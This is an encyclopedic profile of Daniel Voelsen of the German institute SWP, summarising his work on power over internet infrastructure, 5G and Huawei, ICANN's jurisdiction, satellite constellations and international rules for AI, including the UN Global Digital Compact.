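# Daniel Voelsen on International AI Governance and Digital Sovereignty

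## Who is Daniel Voelsen, and how does he understand power over technology?

Daniel Voelsen researches technology and foreign policy at the Stiftung Wissenschaft und Politik (SWP), the German Institute for International and Security Affairs in Berlin, where he heads the Global Issues research division. He writes about who controls the infrastructure of the internet, what governments can agree on about digital technology, and how Germany and the European Union should deal with their reliance on foreign suppliers. Part of this work concerns artificial intelligence, which he treats mostly as he does mobile networks or cloud services, as a source of power for the states and companies that control it.

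He came to the subject from political theory. His doctoral thesis, *Justice and Foreign Rule*, deals with international transitional administration, in which outsiders temporarily govern a territory, as the United Nations did in Kosovo and East Timor. Bernd Ladwig and Wolfgang Seibel supervised it, according to *Dr. Daniel Voelsen*, an alumni page of the Berlin research cluster SCRIPTS. From 2010 to 2017 he worked at Freie Universität Berlin in a research centre on "areas of limited statehood", where the central government cannot fully make or enforce rules. He was also a visiting scholar at Columbia, New York University and Cambridge, according to SWP's profile, *Dr. Daniel Voelsen*. He joined SWP in 2017 and has led the division since 2021. His work up to 2018, including an early SWP paper on AI, *The Global Debate on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), appeared under his former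 name, Daniel Jacob.

### SWP and its papers

SWP is a foundation under German civil law. Its statutes, quoted in SWP's *Legal Status*, commit it to research on international politics and security, and to consulting parliament and government about that research, with the aim of giving independent advice. Its main audience is the Bundestag (the federal parliament) and the government. *German Institute for International and Security Affairs*, by the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, also lists decision-makers in the EU, NATO and the UN as part of the audience.

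SWP gets most of its money from the German state, which it also advises. Each year the Bundestag approves a grant to the institute within the Federal Chancellery's budget. The grant rose from €12.5 million in 2015 to €17.7 million in 2023 and, according to SWP, covers all of its core activities. Outside funders provided another €4.6 million for particular projects in 2023. SWP accepts no research commissions and sets its own agenda, though it consults staff of the parliamentary groups and ministries when it draws up its research framework every three years. Voelsen accordingly writes for German officials and members of parliament, and tends to close with advice to them. The views are his own, since SWP papers express their authors' opinions rather than an institutional position.

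Under SWP's quality-control rules, how much review a text gets depends on its series. Voelsen's Research Papers (*Studien* in German) are about thirty pages long. A colleague, normally from another division, reviews each one, followed by the director or another member of the executive board. A Comment (*Aktuell*) is much shorter and has no footnotes. Only the director of research reviews it, but the author must show the sources to a fact-checker before publication. The review is therefore mostly internal.

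The institute does not review Working Papers. The difference matters for November 2019, when Voelsen published both a Research Paper, *Cracks in the Internet's Foundation* (2019), and a five-page Working Paper, *One World, Two Visions, Multiple Nets?* (2019), on the future of the internet. His written submissions to Bundestag hearings are expert statements to a committee and belong to none of these series. Two of them contain some of his plainest accounts of what he thinks power over technology is.

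### Control as an end and as a means

In October 2023 the Bundestag's committee on digital affairs held a hearing on international digital policy, for which the government was then writing its first strategy. Voelsen's submission, *Schriftliche Einreichung im Vorfeld der Anhörung des Ausschusses für Digitales* (2023), starts from the sociologist Max Weber's definition of politics as the pursuit and exercise of power in relation to a political community. Voelsen applies this definition to digital technology and distinguishes two aims. A government may want to control how people develop the technology and, above all, how they use it. Or it may want the technology as a resource for some further purpose. Voelsen notes that states need digital tools even to make their ordinary claim to authority effective at home.

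International digital policy is then the same pursuit beyond the single state. It covers all activities that aim "to gain, keep and exercise power over the development and use of digital technologies" (translated from the German). This broad definition includes public money for open-source software that people use worldwide and a German veto on a Chinese investment in a satellite company, although neither looks much like diplomacy. But Voelsen does not count a ministry's foreign project merely because it has a digital component. The project has to bear directly on how someone exercises power over digital technology internationally.

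For Voelsen, the central actors are states that try to project power across their borders, most visibly the United States and China, but he also counts the largest technology companies. He includes them partly because a small number of corporations hold an enormous share of economic power, and partly because they shape the global digital order through what they sell. In his view, their products and services always embody political values, so a company can be a political actor even if it doesn't lobby anyone.

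In an earlier submission to the foreign affairs committee, *Schriftliche Einreichung im Vorfeld der Anhörung des Auswärtigen Ausschusses* (2021), Voelsen rejected the classical geopolitical view of companies as "agents" of their home states. Whatever its past merits, he wrote, that assumption does not fit technology firms that operate across borders. He saw an opening for Germany in the tension between firms and governments. Yet in the same text he counted the worldwide success of American social media platforms as a success of American policy, because officials in Washington had long regarded the internet as a vehicle for liberal values. These positions are just barely compatible, since a platform can spread the habits and legal assumptions of its home country without taking orders from it. But if a government can compel a company to hand over data or cut off a service, the company's independent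 outlook gives foreign customers little protection.

Voelsen also holds that power always needs justification. The 2023 submission applies this principle "even under the conditions of the international system" (translated), where no common government exists to supply that justification. *Cracks in the Internet's Foundation* explains the reasoning in more detail, using a definition of governance from the political scientists Thomas Risse and Tanja Börzel: institutionalised coordination that makes collectively binding rules or provides collective goods. Binding rules need justification because someone has to obey them. For Voelsen, useful services need it too if their providers already hold more power than others and the arrangement is likely to keep it that way. Such a provider would still have to justify its power when it offers the world a free technical standard that nobody has to adopt.

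This is recognisably the problem of his thesis, in which outsiders govern people who never chose them. Inside a state, Voelsen's answer is democratic legitimation and limits on those who rule. Between states, he looks to the UN as the forum that includes everyone, but in the 2023 submission he finds it increasingly blocked and unable to do the job. His principle helps identify which arrangements are open to criticism, but is much less useful for deciding which would be good enough.

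### Digital spheres of influence

Voelsen and Matthias Schulze, a colleague at SWP, explain how this power works in "Digital Spheres of Influence", a chapter in *Strategic Rivalry between United States and China* (2020), a Research Paper edited by Barbara Lippert and Volker Perthes. In classical geopolitics, a sphere of influence is a territory in which one power dominates and keeps others out. Schulze and Voelsen argue that digital spheres overlap, because no state or company controls every layer of a digital product. For example, a European application may run on an American operating system over Chinese network equipment. They also argue that borders matter less in a communications network than position, because whoever occupies a central position, through which many others have to pass, can control flows of data and access to services.

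The American sphere grew out of the United States' technological lead in the 1990s and is open in principle, with some controls on exports and foreign investment. China set out to free itself from American technology and then to spread its own, while restricting access to its market. It did this through the industrial strategy "Made in China 2025" and the digital part of its Belt and Road infrastructure programme. Schulze and Voelsen left open whether the two spheres would close off. They expected that to depend on domestic politics and, above all, on how far Washington and Beijing came to see their relationship as a zero-sum game.

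Of the ways a state can use a central position, Schulze and Voelsen have the firmest evidence for espionage. Customers all over the world rent storage and computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which often keep the data in the United States. Much of the world's internet traffic also crosses American servers and cables. American intelligence services can therefore tap communications between foreigners from within the United States, as the documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 revealed, and security agencies can obtain cloud data with a court order. A European prosecutor who needs data from an American server, by contrast, must ask for it. Where companies store data and route traffic has thus given one state power over the residents of others.

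Developers also have a quieter form of influence through default settings, which Schulze and Voelsen call "politics by default". They build assumptions into a product, such as views on free speech or user privacy, and most users never change the settings. Facebook reflects American assumptions, WeChat reflects Chinese ones, and Uber spread an Anglo-Saxon idea of economic competition. Switching becomes expensive once an organisation has arranged its work around a product, which is why almost every government in the world depended on Microsoft Windows. But a large customer also has power over a central supplier. In the chapter's example, the EU's data protection regulation forced American companies to adopt stricter practices because they could not afford to lose the European market.

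The harshest instrument is interruption, by blocking a service, removing software from an app store, withholding updates, or sabotage. In 2020, the chapter had less evidence for this instrument than for the others. American export restrictions had cut the Chinese company Huawei off from its suppliers, but it was only a hypothetical scenario that a deliberate shutdown of Amazon's or Google's services would paralyse European companies. Voelsen returned to that scenario in a 2026 chapter on Europe's dependence on the United States.

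Schulze and Voelsen write that states outside the two spheres can join one, use both, or reduce their dependence. Estonia had gone furthest in reducing dependence, with locally developed technology in almost all of its public administration. They thought Europe would most likely mix American and Chinese technology, but that this would be acceptable only if Europe first worked out which dependencies it could tolerate and what it could offer or withhold in return, such as industrial machinery or medical research. A full European sphere would require spending billions of euros over several decades in fields like semiconductors.

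### Centrality and the shape of the internet

The idea that position in a network confers power predates Voelsen's work. His 2021 submission cites the 2019 article "Weaponized Interdependence", in which the American political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain how states exploit the hubs of global economic networks to coerce others. Voelsen and the internet policy researcher Julia Pohle applied the idea to the internet as a whole in two related 2022 articles, "Centrality and power" in the journal *Policy & Internet* and, in German, *Das Netz und die Netze*.

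The German article uses network theory to trace conflicts over the internet from the 1990s, when early enthusiasts thought governments could not control it, to today's claims of sovereignty over it. Pohle and Voelsen find that democratic states, authoritarian states and big technology companies are all trying to consolidate their control over parts of the network. These efforts change the structure of the whole network and strengthen authoritarian ideas of order. Pohle and Voelsen think it is premature to say the internet is breaking up, though it will look that way to someone who expected a single, free, worldwide network. With several powerful sub-networks, the internet is more plural than before but not yet fragmented.

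Voelsen had sounded more alarmed in the 2019 Working Paper, where he warned of "multiple nets" with powerful gatekeepers at the crossings. Even then, he expected power to shift towards whoever controls the links, rather than global communication to collapse. This is the same worry about centrality.

### Two models of who decides

If power over the internet needs justification, it matters a great deal who takes part in decisions about it. The Working Paper contrasts two models. In the multistakeholder model, governments, companies, civil society and technical experts all take part, and coordination is as open and voluntary as possible. In the multilateral model, governments decide among themselves. This model is based on the old telephone system, in which each state had authority over its national network and treaties connected the networks.

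The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), based in California, is the most prominent example of the multistakeholder model. Every device on the internet needs a numerical address, and the Domain Name System translates names such as example.com into these addresses. This directory is a strict hierarchy with a single database, the root zone, at the top, even though the internet is often described as decentralised. ICANN manages the root zone and sets the binding rules for allocating names and addresses. Its board makes the decisions, and several advisory bodies participate through formal procedures. States that prefer the multilateral model would rather give such authority to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency whose members are governments.

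The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) combines elements of both. It is an annual UN meeting created by the World Summit on the Information Society of 2005, but companies, researchers and activists attend alongside governments, and it cannot take binding decisions. When Voelsen described it in 2019, its mandate was temporary and it was in difficulty. France had stepped in to host the 2018 meeting only a few months before it was due, and critics complained that the link to the UN gave states too much influence. Governments have since made the forum permanent through the outcome document of the UN's twenty-year review of the summit, as CADE reports in *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document*. The General Assembly adopted the document by consensus on 17 December 2025, according to ITU's *WSIS+20 Review*.

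Voelsen warns against using the two models to sort states into opposing camps. States that praise the multistakeholder model often insist on their sovereignty when a decision affects them, and some people in states that favour government control oppose it. He prefers the multistakeholder model but doesn't idealise it. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's basic standards, is open to anyone in principle, but most people lack the expertise to take part. In 2019, ten of the twelve members of its supervisory board worked for companies in the internet industry.

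## What does he say about the networks that carry the internet?

In *Cracks in the Internet's Foundation*, Voelsen examines three parts of the internet's infrastructure: the Domain Name System (DNS), the protocol that directs data between networks, and undersea cables. Engineers designed DNS and the protocol decades ago for a much smaller network whose operators largely trusted each other. Specialists have long known how to make both safer, but few operators have adopted the fixes.

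Voelsen blames the way companies and engineers govern the internet. They agree on technical standards voluntarily, and nobody can order a network operator to use them. This worked while the people involved knew each other, but it works badly when there are too many of them for personal trust, when governments disagree about the aim, or when a repair costs money and brings in no revenue. Cost has slowed the spread of IPv6, a newer address format with room for far more devices. No government objects to it, but operators have been reluctant to pay for a change they cannot charge to their customers.

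### Names and addresses

In DNS poisoning, an attacker plants a false entry in part of the DNS, the internet's address directory. This can send visitors to a copy of the site they wanted, which collects passwords or installs malicious software. Encrypted certificates offer some protection because the browser displays a warning if the server cannot present the right one. But in 2019 only 70 to 80 per cent of websites used them, and attackers could use legitimate certificates on fake sites.

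A more direct remedy, the Domain Name System Security Extensions (DNSSEC), adds digital signatures to the directory's data so that a computer can check where the data comes from. DNSSEC is complicated and prone to errors, and it does not protect privacy. When Voelsen was writing, DNS requests normally travelled unencrypted, so others could easily see which sites a person looked up, and many governments used this to block particular sites. Newer methods encrypt the requests.

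Voelsen wants the EU to require internet providers and the companies that register domain names to use DNSSEC, and to require providers to encrypt their customers' DNS requests. Opponents include police and intelligence services, including those in democracies, where authorities use DNS filters against child sexual abuse material. Network operators dislike the expense and would lose some of their usual ways of managing traffic.

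The browser makers Mozilla and Google had already begun to encrypt requests on their own. But in its trial, Mozilla initially sent the requests to a single American company, Cloudflare, and Google used the data from its DNS service to improve its products. Users gained protection from their internet provider by trusting a large technology company instead. Voelsen also worries that a company as powerful as Google might one day loosen its connection to the shared directory, though he admits this is speculation.

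### Routes

The internet consists of many separately run networks belonging to internet providers, large companies and public bodies. They use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to each other which destinations they can reach and how fast. Each network uses these combined announcements as a kind of map to choose a route for its data. Nobody systematically checks whether the announcements are true.

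On 30 July 2018 the Telecommunication Company of Iran announced to other networks that it had the best route to the servers of Telegram, a messaging service. Those networks accepted the announcement, passed it on and sent Telegram's traffic to Iran, where the company could inspect, filter or discard it. The redirection lasted about an hour and made the service unusable. The government had already tried to block Telegram earlier that year, but intent is hard to prove because a false announcement can result from a simple configuration error.

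Iran is not the only example. In April 2010 China Telecom drew traffic through Chinese servers for 18 minutes, including data for US government and military domains. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe how the US National Security Agency also redirected traffic, and give Yemen as the example. Governments therefore have a reason to leave routing insecure, even though they need it to be secure for their own communications.

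One proposed remedy, BGPsec, would have networks certify their routing information and accept only certified information from others. The Internet Society, a non-governmental organisation, has drawn up a list of practical security measures, but few companies had signed up to it by 2019. Operators would have to pay for new equipment. They would also have to disclose accurate information about their capacity, and so lose one way to steer traffic through their networks.

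Voelsen suggests that the EU require better routing security within Europe and tell operators to prefer secure routes. This differs from "Schengen routing", a 2013 idea for keeping European data on European soil, because a well-secured route through another continent could take precedence over a badly secured one through Europe. He does not discuss the drawback that an honest network unable to afford certification would lose traffic just as a dishonest one would.

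### Submarine cables

Private companies own about 95 per cent of the world's submarine cables. Reusing an existing route and landing point costs them much less than developing a new one, so the cables bunch together. Almost all data connections between Europe and Asia pass through the Suez Canal, and most of those between North and South America land at Fortaleza in Brazil.

Currents, sharp debris and fishing nets cause most of the damage to undersea cables. In 2019 Voelsen knew of no public case in which a state had deliberately cut an internet cable, and he thought a widespread failure unlikely. But banks and logistics companies need data almost instantly, so even a temporary break between Europe and the United States would be expensive. Tonga had just had a smaller disruption. Its only cable was badly damaged in January 2019, and for about two weeks the islanders had to manage with a satellite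 link, whose limited capacity went to essential services such as banking.

More routes, more landing sites and a wider mix of technology would make the network safer, but private operators avoid the cost and no global body sets binding rules for them. Voelsen recommends that the EU offer them incentives to avoid the bottlenecks. He also wants the EU to spend development money on better connections for African countries. Companies prefer to build where business already exists, which leaves poorly connected countries at a lasting economic disadvantage. Helping these countries might also win Germany allies in disputes over internet governance. Voelsen is less specific here than on the DNS or routing, and he doesn't specify routes or amounts of money.

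### Repairing the European part of a shared network

Voelsen turns to the EU because he sees no global institution that could impose these repairs. ICANN, the body that runs the DNS, lacks the legitimacy to settle political disputes. Governments in the ITU decide by consensus, and Western states have used that rule to block a larger role for it. He therefore advises Germany to defend the common address system worldwide and pursue improvements within Europe that "complement" the shared network. Unlike a separate European address directory, signed directory data and encrypted requests meet this condition, because Europeans who use them can still reach servers everywhere else.

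This advice stems from the fear of a split internet. Voelsen distinguishes between services and infrastructure. Governments already regulate or block websites differently, but these services still run on common protocols, and he thinks it is misleading to say that such differences fragment the internet. A split in the address system or the basic protocols would be far more serious. China already had a largely closed network with state-controlled connections to the rest of the world, and in April 2019 Russia passed a law that referred to building a Russian DNS.

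In *One World, Two Visions, Multiple Nets?*, written for that year's Internet Governance Forum, Voelsen explains why governments find this course attractive. The argument over whether ICANN or the ITU should be in charge had reached a stalemate, but a state can rebuild its own network without anyone's consent. He says the internet's defenders should promise not to attack its core systems. They should also stop exploiting weaknesses in addressing and routing for espionage, a demand that would apply to the United States as well as its rivals.

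### The internet from orbit

Satellites offer another way to avoid the bottlenecks in undersea cables. In *Internet from Space*, Voelsen (2021) considers the plans of American and Chinese companies to put thousands of satellites into low Earth orbit. Older communications satellites are 35,786 kilometres above the equator, where they stay over the same point on Earth. At that distance, the delay is noticeable in a video call. Satellites in low orbit, at 160 to 2,000 kilometres, respond faster but soon pass out of view, so an operator needs a dense network of them to keep every customer connected.

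Reusable rockets and mass production made such constellations affordable. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the Starlink constellation, put the cost of building and launching one satellite at $500,000. A satellite in the higher orbit cost between $150 million and $500 million. But a constellation can't simply replace cables. At Starlink's stated capacity of 17 gigabits per second per satellite, 10,000 satellites could in theory exchange 170 terabits per second with users on the ground, less than the 180 terabits per second that 2Africa, a single planned cable around Africa, was to carry.

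Voelsen thinks satellite constellations are useful because they can reach places without good connections and provide a second system if cables fail. At the time, 3.6 billion people had no internet access. He doubted that they could pay enough to finance the constellations and expected the companies to seek development aid.

The danger is that one satellite company could control the whole path. On the ground, different firms usually own the long-distance cables, the exchange points and the local connections. A satellite operator could provide all three services and sell access directly to users, giving its home government a means to monitor or restrict the traffic. The ITU coordinates radio frequencies largely on a first-come, first-served basis, which also favours early entrants. Voelsen adds that the internet adopted open standards because many different networks had to work together. If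 a few operators ran most of the infrastructure, they would still need to coordinate, but they would no longer need standards that outsiders can use.

He describes two fictional versions of 2035, which he does not present as forecasts. In "Global Oligopolies", two Western satellite constellations and one Chinese one carry almost 60 per cent of the world's internet traffic. The US government hands management of the DNS to Starlink, China and Russia build their own version, and companies stop investing in new submarine cables. A faulty software update then cuts off almost all of South America. The traffic share is hard to reconcile with the capacity figures unless satellites improve enormously, but the story shows how satellites intended as a backup for submarine cables could weaken the cable network.

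In "Regulated Competition", new World Trade Organization (WTO) rules mostly restrict satellite operators to supplying local internet providers. Europe builds a third constellation with Japanese help. This is the better outcome, but the United States, China and Russia shut out the European system, and large parts of the world are still divided into two separate digital spheres.

Voelsen advises using satellites alongside fibre and submarine cables, so that Europe does not depend on any one technology or supplier. He says EU countries should agree on common conditions for licensing foreign constellations, for example on data protection and minimum service. He also recommends a European constellation, which he expected to need several billion euros of public money.

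Starlink has grown much faster than in Voelsen's scenarios. SpaceX launched its 10,000th Starlink satellite in October 2025, and he had imagined each Western constellation reaching roughly that size in 2035. Amazon and a Chinese state-owned company have also begun to launch large constellations, and the British operator OneWeb merged with France's Eutelsat in 2023. The EU has followed his main recommendation with IRIS², a constellation of about 290 satellites. It signed the contract in December 2024 and planned to begin full service around 2030. IRIS² would give European governments an alternative for their own communications, but it is far too small to provide internet access on Starlink's scale. His second scenario depends on WTO rules that do not exist.

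### Huawei and the mobile networks

In early 2019 the United States was pressing its allies to exclude the Chinese company Huawei from their new 5G mobile networks. In *5G, Huawei und die Sicherheit unserer Kommunikationsnetze*, Voelsen (2019) distinguishes between the fear of espionage, the fear of sabotage, and the question of how much Germany should depend on foreign technology.

Critics feared that Huawei could build secret "back doors" into its equipment. Voelsen finds the term misleading, because all suppliers need remote access for maintenance. The important question is whether someone could use that access to spy. Copying all the traffic would be conspicuous, but a supplier could probably pick out the data of particular senders or recipients unnoticed. Inspection cannot rule this out. Germany's cybersecurity agency examined Huawei's program code, but the company could change it remotely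 afterwards. The British intelligence agency GCHQ said in 2018 that it could not vouch for the code actually running in Huawei's products.

Voelsen's answer is end-to-end encryption, which allows only the sender and the recipient to read a message. It works no matter who supplies the network, so it also protects against American spying. Jan-Peter Kleinhans, of the think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, made the same case for encryption in a statement to the Bundestag. He added that infected emails had been a far more efficient tool for industrial espionage than mobile networks. Voelsen slightly overstates the case when he calls intercepted encrypted data useless, because encryption often doesn't hide who contacted whom and when.

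It also does nothing to stop a supplier from disrupting the network. Voelsen thought a complete shutdown conceivable only in a massive conflict between states, since it would do enormous damage to Huawei and the Chinese government. He considered small disruptions more plausible. Once factories relied on 5G, even a brief failure could be costly, and the culprit could pass it off as an accident. He suggested running several technically independent 5G networks, despite the extra expense. Kleinhans considered effective sabotage extremely difficult and unlikely, but also saw a benefit in varied equipment. However, only Huawei, Ericsson and Nokia sold 5G radio equipment on the world market, so a ban on Huawei would leave operators with even less variety.

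Better network security does not resolve Europe's long-term technological dependence on China, which Kleinhans (2019) also treats as a completely separate problem. Voelsen described three courses for Germany without choosing between them: continuing to allow Huawei, siding with the United States and largely excluding it, or buying only from European companies. Either of the last two would probably raise costs and delay the new network. Buying only from European companies would also exclude American and South Korean suppliers, and Washington's reaction would be unpredictable.

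Four months later he did take a position, together with Tim Rühlig of the Swedish Institute of International Affairs and John Seaman of the French institute Ifri. In *5G and the US–China Tech Rivalry*, Rühlig, Seaman and Voelsen (2019) favour "geopolitics light", which combines strong technical security with some openly political criteria for suppliers. Governments could, for instance, demand transparency about a company's finances and management. Europe could then respond to the political risk without fully joining the American confrontation with China. They concede that a country whose companies lose market access will see a geopolitical motive anyway. They also criticise Germany and Britain for neglecting encryption, probably because their police forces feared it would hamper investigations.

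European policy has since moved towards exclusion. In January 2020 the EU agreed on the 5G "toolbox", a set of measures that advised member states to restrict high-risk suppliers. Germany did not reach an agreement with its network operators until July 2024. The operators agreed to remove components made by Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese company, from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026, and to replace the two companies' critical management systems in the rest of the network by the end of 2029. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed giving the EU power to require the removal of high-risk suppliers.

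The German agreement resembles "geopolitics light", since much of Huawei's radio hardware can stay. But it relies on separating the core from the radio network, which Voelsen had considered unworkable in 5G, where radio equipment alone gives its supplier extensive access. Replacing the management systems should reduce that access, though five years is a long time to wait if the risk is serious.

### Who controls ICANN?

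The American government supervised the top level of the DNS until 2016, when it left the task to ICANN on condition that no government or international organisation would control it. But ICANN remained a private company under Californian law, so it was still subject to American jurisdiction. In 2018, during Donald Trump's first term, an agency of the US Commerce Department publicly asked whether to reverse the transfer. Voelsen wrote in *Cracks in the Internet's Foundation* that he did not expect this to happen, but that the question had made the real balance of power very clear.

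He advised then that ICANN keep to its technical tasks, because every political dispute weakened its authority. One example was WHOIS, a system for looking up who owns a domain. European data protection law restricts access to this information, while the United States and others wanted it for their police. Voelsen proposed that ICANN let each registry follow the law of its own jurisdiction instead of imposing a worldwide rule. Some disputes would remain, such as the one over the domain ending .amazon, which the company Amazon wanted and countries in the Amazon region opposed.

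By April 2025 he was much more worried. *Technologiepolitik unter Trump II* (Voelsen, 2025) describes a possible American takeover of ICANN as probably the greatest danger in internet governance. He feared that other states would respond by leaving the common system and that the global internet would break up into separate networks. If there were rival directories, the same domain name might lead to different sites in different countries, or to none. He advised Germany to follow the debate in Washington closely, seek allies and prepare for a conflict with the United States. He also suggested exploring cooperation with the state of California.

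A year later, Alexandra Paulus and Voelsen recommended that the German government press for ICANN to move its headquarters from California to a place outside American jurisdiction. Their chapter appears in *With, Without, Against Washington*, edited by Lippert and Mair (2026). In one of their conflict scenarios, the Commerce Department retakes control of ICANN, and Greenland's government websites then disappear from the internet. The proposal is very brief and does not name a new location or explain how ICANN would move.

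There are good reasons to hesitate before relocating ICANN. It would come under the law of its new host country unless that country granted it special immunity. Verisign, the American company that runs .com, would remain subject to American law in any case. A campaign for relocation would also reopen the question of who should supervise ICANN, and the governments that prefer the ITU would surely push for it. Voelsen wanted to protect ICANN from that kind of political fight in 2019. The campaign could even provoke the takeover it was meant to prevent, and Paulus and Voelsen acknowledge that Washington would probably regard European precautions as an affront.

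Timing is another difficulty. They list the move among short- to medium-term measures, but ICANN would have to agree to it, and its members include the American companies and officials most likely to object. When the chapter appeared in March 2026, the American takeover was still a scenario and ICANN was still headquartered in California.

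## What does he think international rules for AI and digital technology can achieve?

Governments argue over who should control ICANN, which already exists, but for AI they would have to agree on most of the rules from scratch. Voelsen has become steadily less confident that they can. He called for international regulation in 2018, but by 2025 he was advising Europe to plan without it.

### Rules for sensitive uses of AI

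In May 2018 Voelsen and Marcel Dickow, then head of SWP's International Security division, called for international regulation of AI in "politically sensitive areas". Their first concern was governments using AI to coerce people. Police in the United States and Britain were already using it to predict where crimes would happen and who would commit them, and some American courts consulted it when setting sentences. The most extreme example they gave was China's planned "Social Credit System", which they expected to rate citizens automatically on almost everything they did. The system instead became a mix of blacklists and local schemes. They also wanted rules for autonomous weapons and for companies that use AI to assess borrowers or job applicants.

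Dickow and Voelsen worried that responsibility for serious decisions was passing to systems that people could barely understand. They wanted governments to adapt existing law to AI, and did not propose a new treaty. They had in mind mainly the human rights to privacy, due process and equal treatment, and the law of war, which requires soldiers to judge whether an attack is necessary and appropriate. States also have to protect human rights against private companies. Since most of the companies work across borders, national laws would not be enough.

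Dickow and Voelsen argued that public bodies and companies should disclose where they use AI and for what purpose, and that developers should build systems that report their own error rates. They also argued that human control must mean more than clicking "yes" or "no" on a screen. In their fictitious example, a company sells the German military software that analyses satellite images and suggests where to deploy troops. An independent body would check the training data, and the local commanders would have to examine each result and document that they had done so. Dickow and Voelsen rejected making AI systems themselves legally liable because they wanted identifiable people to answer for the consequences.

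They described systems that could each do one narrow task, so that a program trained on photographs of dogs and cats could not handle a picture of a wolf. They knew of no concept for building a machine with more general abilities. General-purpose models have since made this account outdated, but the warning about biased data has held up better. Even if a company hides applicants' gender from a hiring system, the system may still pick up other details that correlate with it. The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers much of what they listed as civilian uses, including policing, credit and hiring, but it is a regional law and exempts military uses.

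### AI as an aid to negotiators

Voelsen has also considered AI as a tool for the diplomats who negotiate such rules. He and Volker Stanzel, a former German ambassador, tried it out on two cases in *Diplomacy and Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

One case was Germany and Austria's failed attempt to form a customs union in 1930 and 1931, which France and Czechoslovakia opposed. The German company Aleph Alpha fed its language model a summary of a German diplomatic instruction from March 1931 and produced five possible continuations. One of them absurdly had Germany excluding Austria from the union. Another included the idea of bringing in Czechoslovakia, which Stanzel and Voelsen thought the German negotiators had largely neglected. But they also report that a German official had already suggested this in February 1931, so the idea was not new. The model may also have been trained on later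 accounts of the affair.

For the other case, SWP worked with the German Foreign Office to predict votes in the UN General Assembly. They trained a model on past votes and on data about each country, such as its type of government. The model predicted that 37 states would change their position on a Russian-led resolution, adopted in December 2019, to begin work on a cybercrime treaty. Stanzel and Voelsen removed the United States, Canada and South Korea as obviously implausible. Of the remaining 34 predictions, 21 were correct, but the model missed another 19 states that changed their position.

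That is much better than chance, since only about a fifth of all member states changed position. But Stanzel and Voelsen did not test the model against the forecasts of experienced diplomats, a comparison they admit would decide whether it is worth using. They also warn that such systems make many errors, cannot identify causes and do not explain their results. These limits are those of the technology in 2021, but their main principle does not depend on the technology: people with a democratic mandate should decide what a country wants from a negotiation and what it will give up in return.

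### Defending the remaining freedoms

In December 2022 the German government was preparing its first strategy for international digital policy. In *Deutschlands erste Strategie zur internationalen Digitalpolitik*, Voelsen (2022) advised it to concentrate on trade, development aid for digital infrastructure, and the defence of human rights and democracy. He did not expect countries to converge on common standards. Many would never adopt European data protection, for example, so he suggested ways to trade despite this, such as removing names from personal data before it crosses a border.

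Voelsen thought international cooperation was failing because separate forums dealt with related questions, geopolitical conflict blocked many of them, and the United States put less effort than before into developing international organisations. Germany had long championed the multistakeholder model, but he thought this was no longer enough and that Germany needed its own view of which tasks belonged to the UN, regional bodies, bilateral talks and multistakeholder forums.

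In his 2023 submission to the Bundestag, Voelsen recommends that Germany work with like-minded states because it has little influence on its own. He points particularly to the G7 and the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights on the internet. But an alliance of liberal states could harden existing divisions, so he wants Germany to stay active in the UN and the G20, even if it can find agreement only on isolated points. He also suggests paying for researchers and civil society groups to attend international negotiations, in the hope that they will ease the conflict between governments, though he notes that they have no mandate to make binding decisions.

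Voelsen's immediate priority is to defend the freedoms that still exist in the digital order. He concedes that this may sound very defensive, but says Germany's more ambitious goals soon meet resistance beyond its close allies. He wants to protect open technical standards from dominant companies and from China's attempts to shape them for its own ends, and to protect encryption from governments, including democratic ones, that want to weaken it. Germany can help protect encryption without a global agreement by funding secure software that people use worldwide.

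### The Global Digital Compact

The UN was meanwhile seeking a larger role. Secretary-General António Guterres had been working on this since 2018, and the effort was meant to lead to a Global Digital Compact among all member states. In *Der Global Digital Compact der Vereinten Nationen* (2024), Voelsen and Lisa Voigt, a research assistant in his division, examined the draft of 26 June 2024. Governments adopted the final text about three months after that draft.

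The draft of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024) had five goals: to close the gap in access to technology, make the digital economy more inclusive, uphold human rights online, share data more fairly, and strengthen the governance of new technologies such as AI. Voelsen and Voigt thought that only precise commitments would have much effect, but that governments fought harder over commitments the more precise they were.

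They welcomed the clear commitment to human rights and the promise to connect every school to the internet by 2030. Much of the rest was vague or postponed. Governments gave themselves until 2030 just to agree on how to measure internet access, which risked at least five more years without real progress. The G7 countries had spent years developing a concept called "data free flow with trust", but it disappeared after the first discussions because it had no majority. The draft kept some of the idea in a phrase about enabling data "to flow with trust".

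The AI section had the same weakness. Governments wanted AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy" and its governance to be "balanced", "inclusive" and "risk-based". Voelsen and Voigt find these words unobjectionable but so open to interpretation that they see no common goal in them. The final compact kept this vocabulary.

Negotiators had also restricted the AI section to non-military uses, which left out an especially sensitive question. A July 2025 draft from the UN General Assembly, part of the follow-up work, kept this restriction. The Pact for the Future, the broader agreement to which the compact is an annex, mentions military AI but commits governments to little more than continuing to assess the risks.

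The most concrete AI proposal was an international scientific panel, modelled loosely on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. An earlier draft would have let it study other emerging technologies too. Voelsen and Voigt considered the restriction to AI a missed opportunity, because the UN might build an elaborate body with no mandate for the next technology, but the final version kept the restriction. In August 2025 governments adopted the details without a vote in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*. The panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms, and its task is to assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, according to Arab News' *UN creates artificial intelligence advisory panel*. So far the narrow mandate has done little harm, since AI is the technology governments most need advice on.

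Alongside the panel, the UN was to hold a yearly dialogue on AI governance. The compact's first draft invited "all relevant stakeholders", but by June 2024 the dialogue had become a meeting of member states, with others only providing input. Voelsen and Voigt saw this as a direct challenge to the multistakeholder model. Governments reversed the change before adopting the compact, so the dialogue is now open to other stakeholders as well as governments. Governments scheduled the first one for July 2026 in Geneva.

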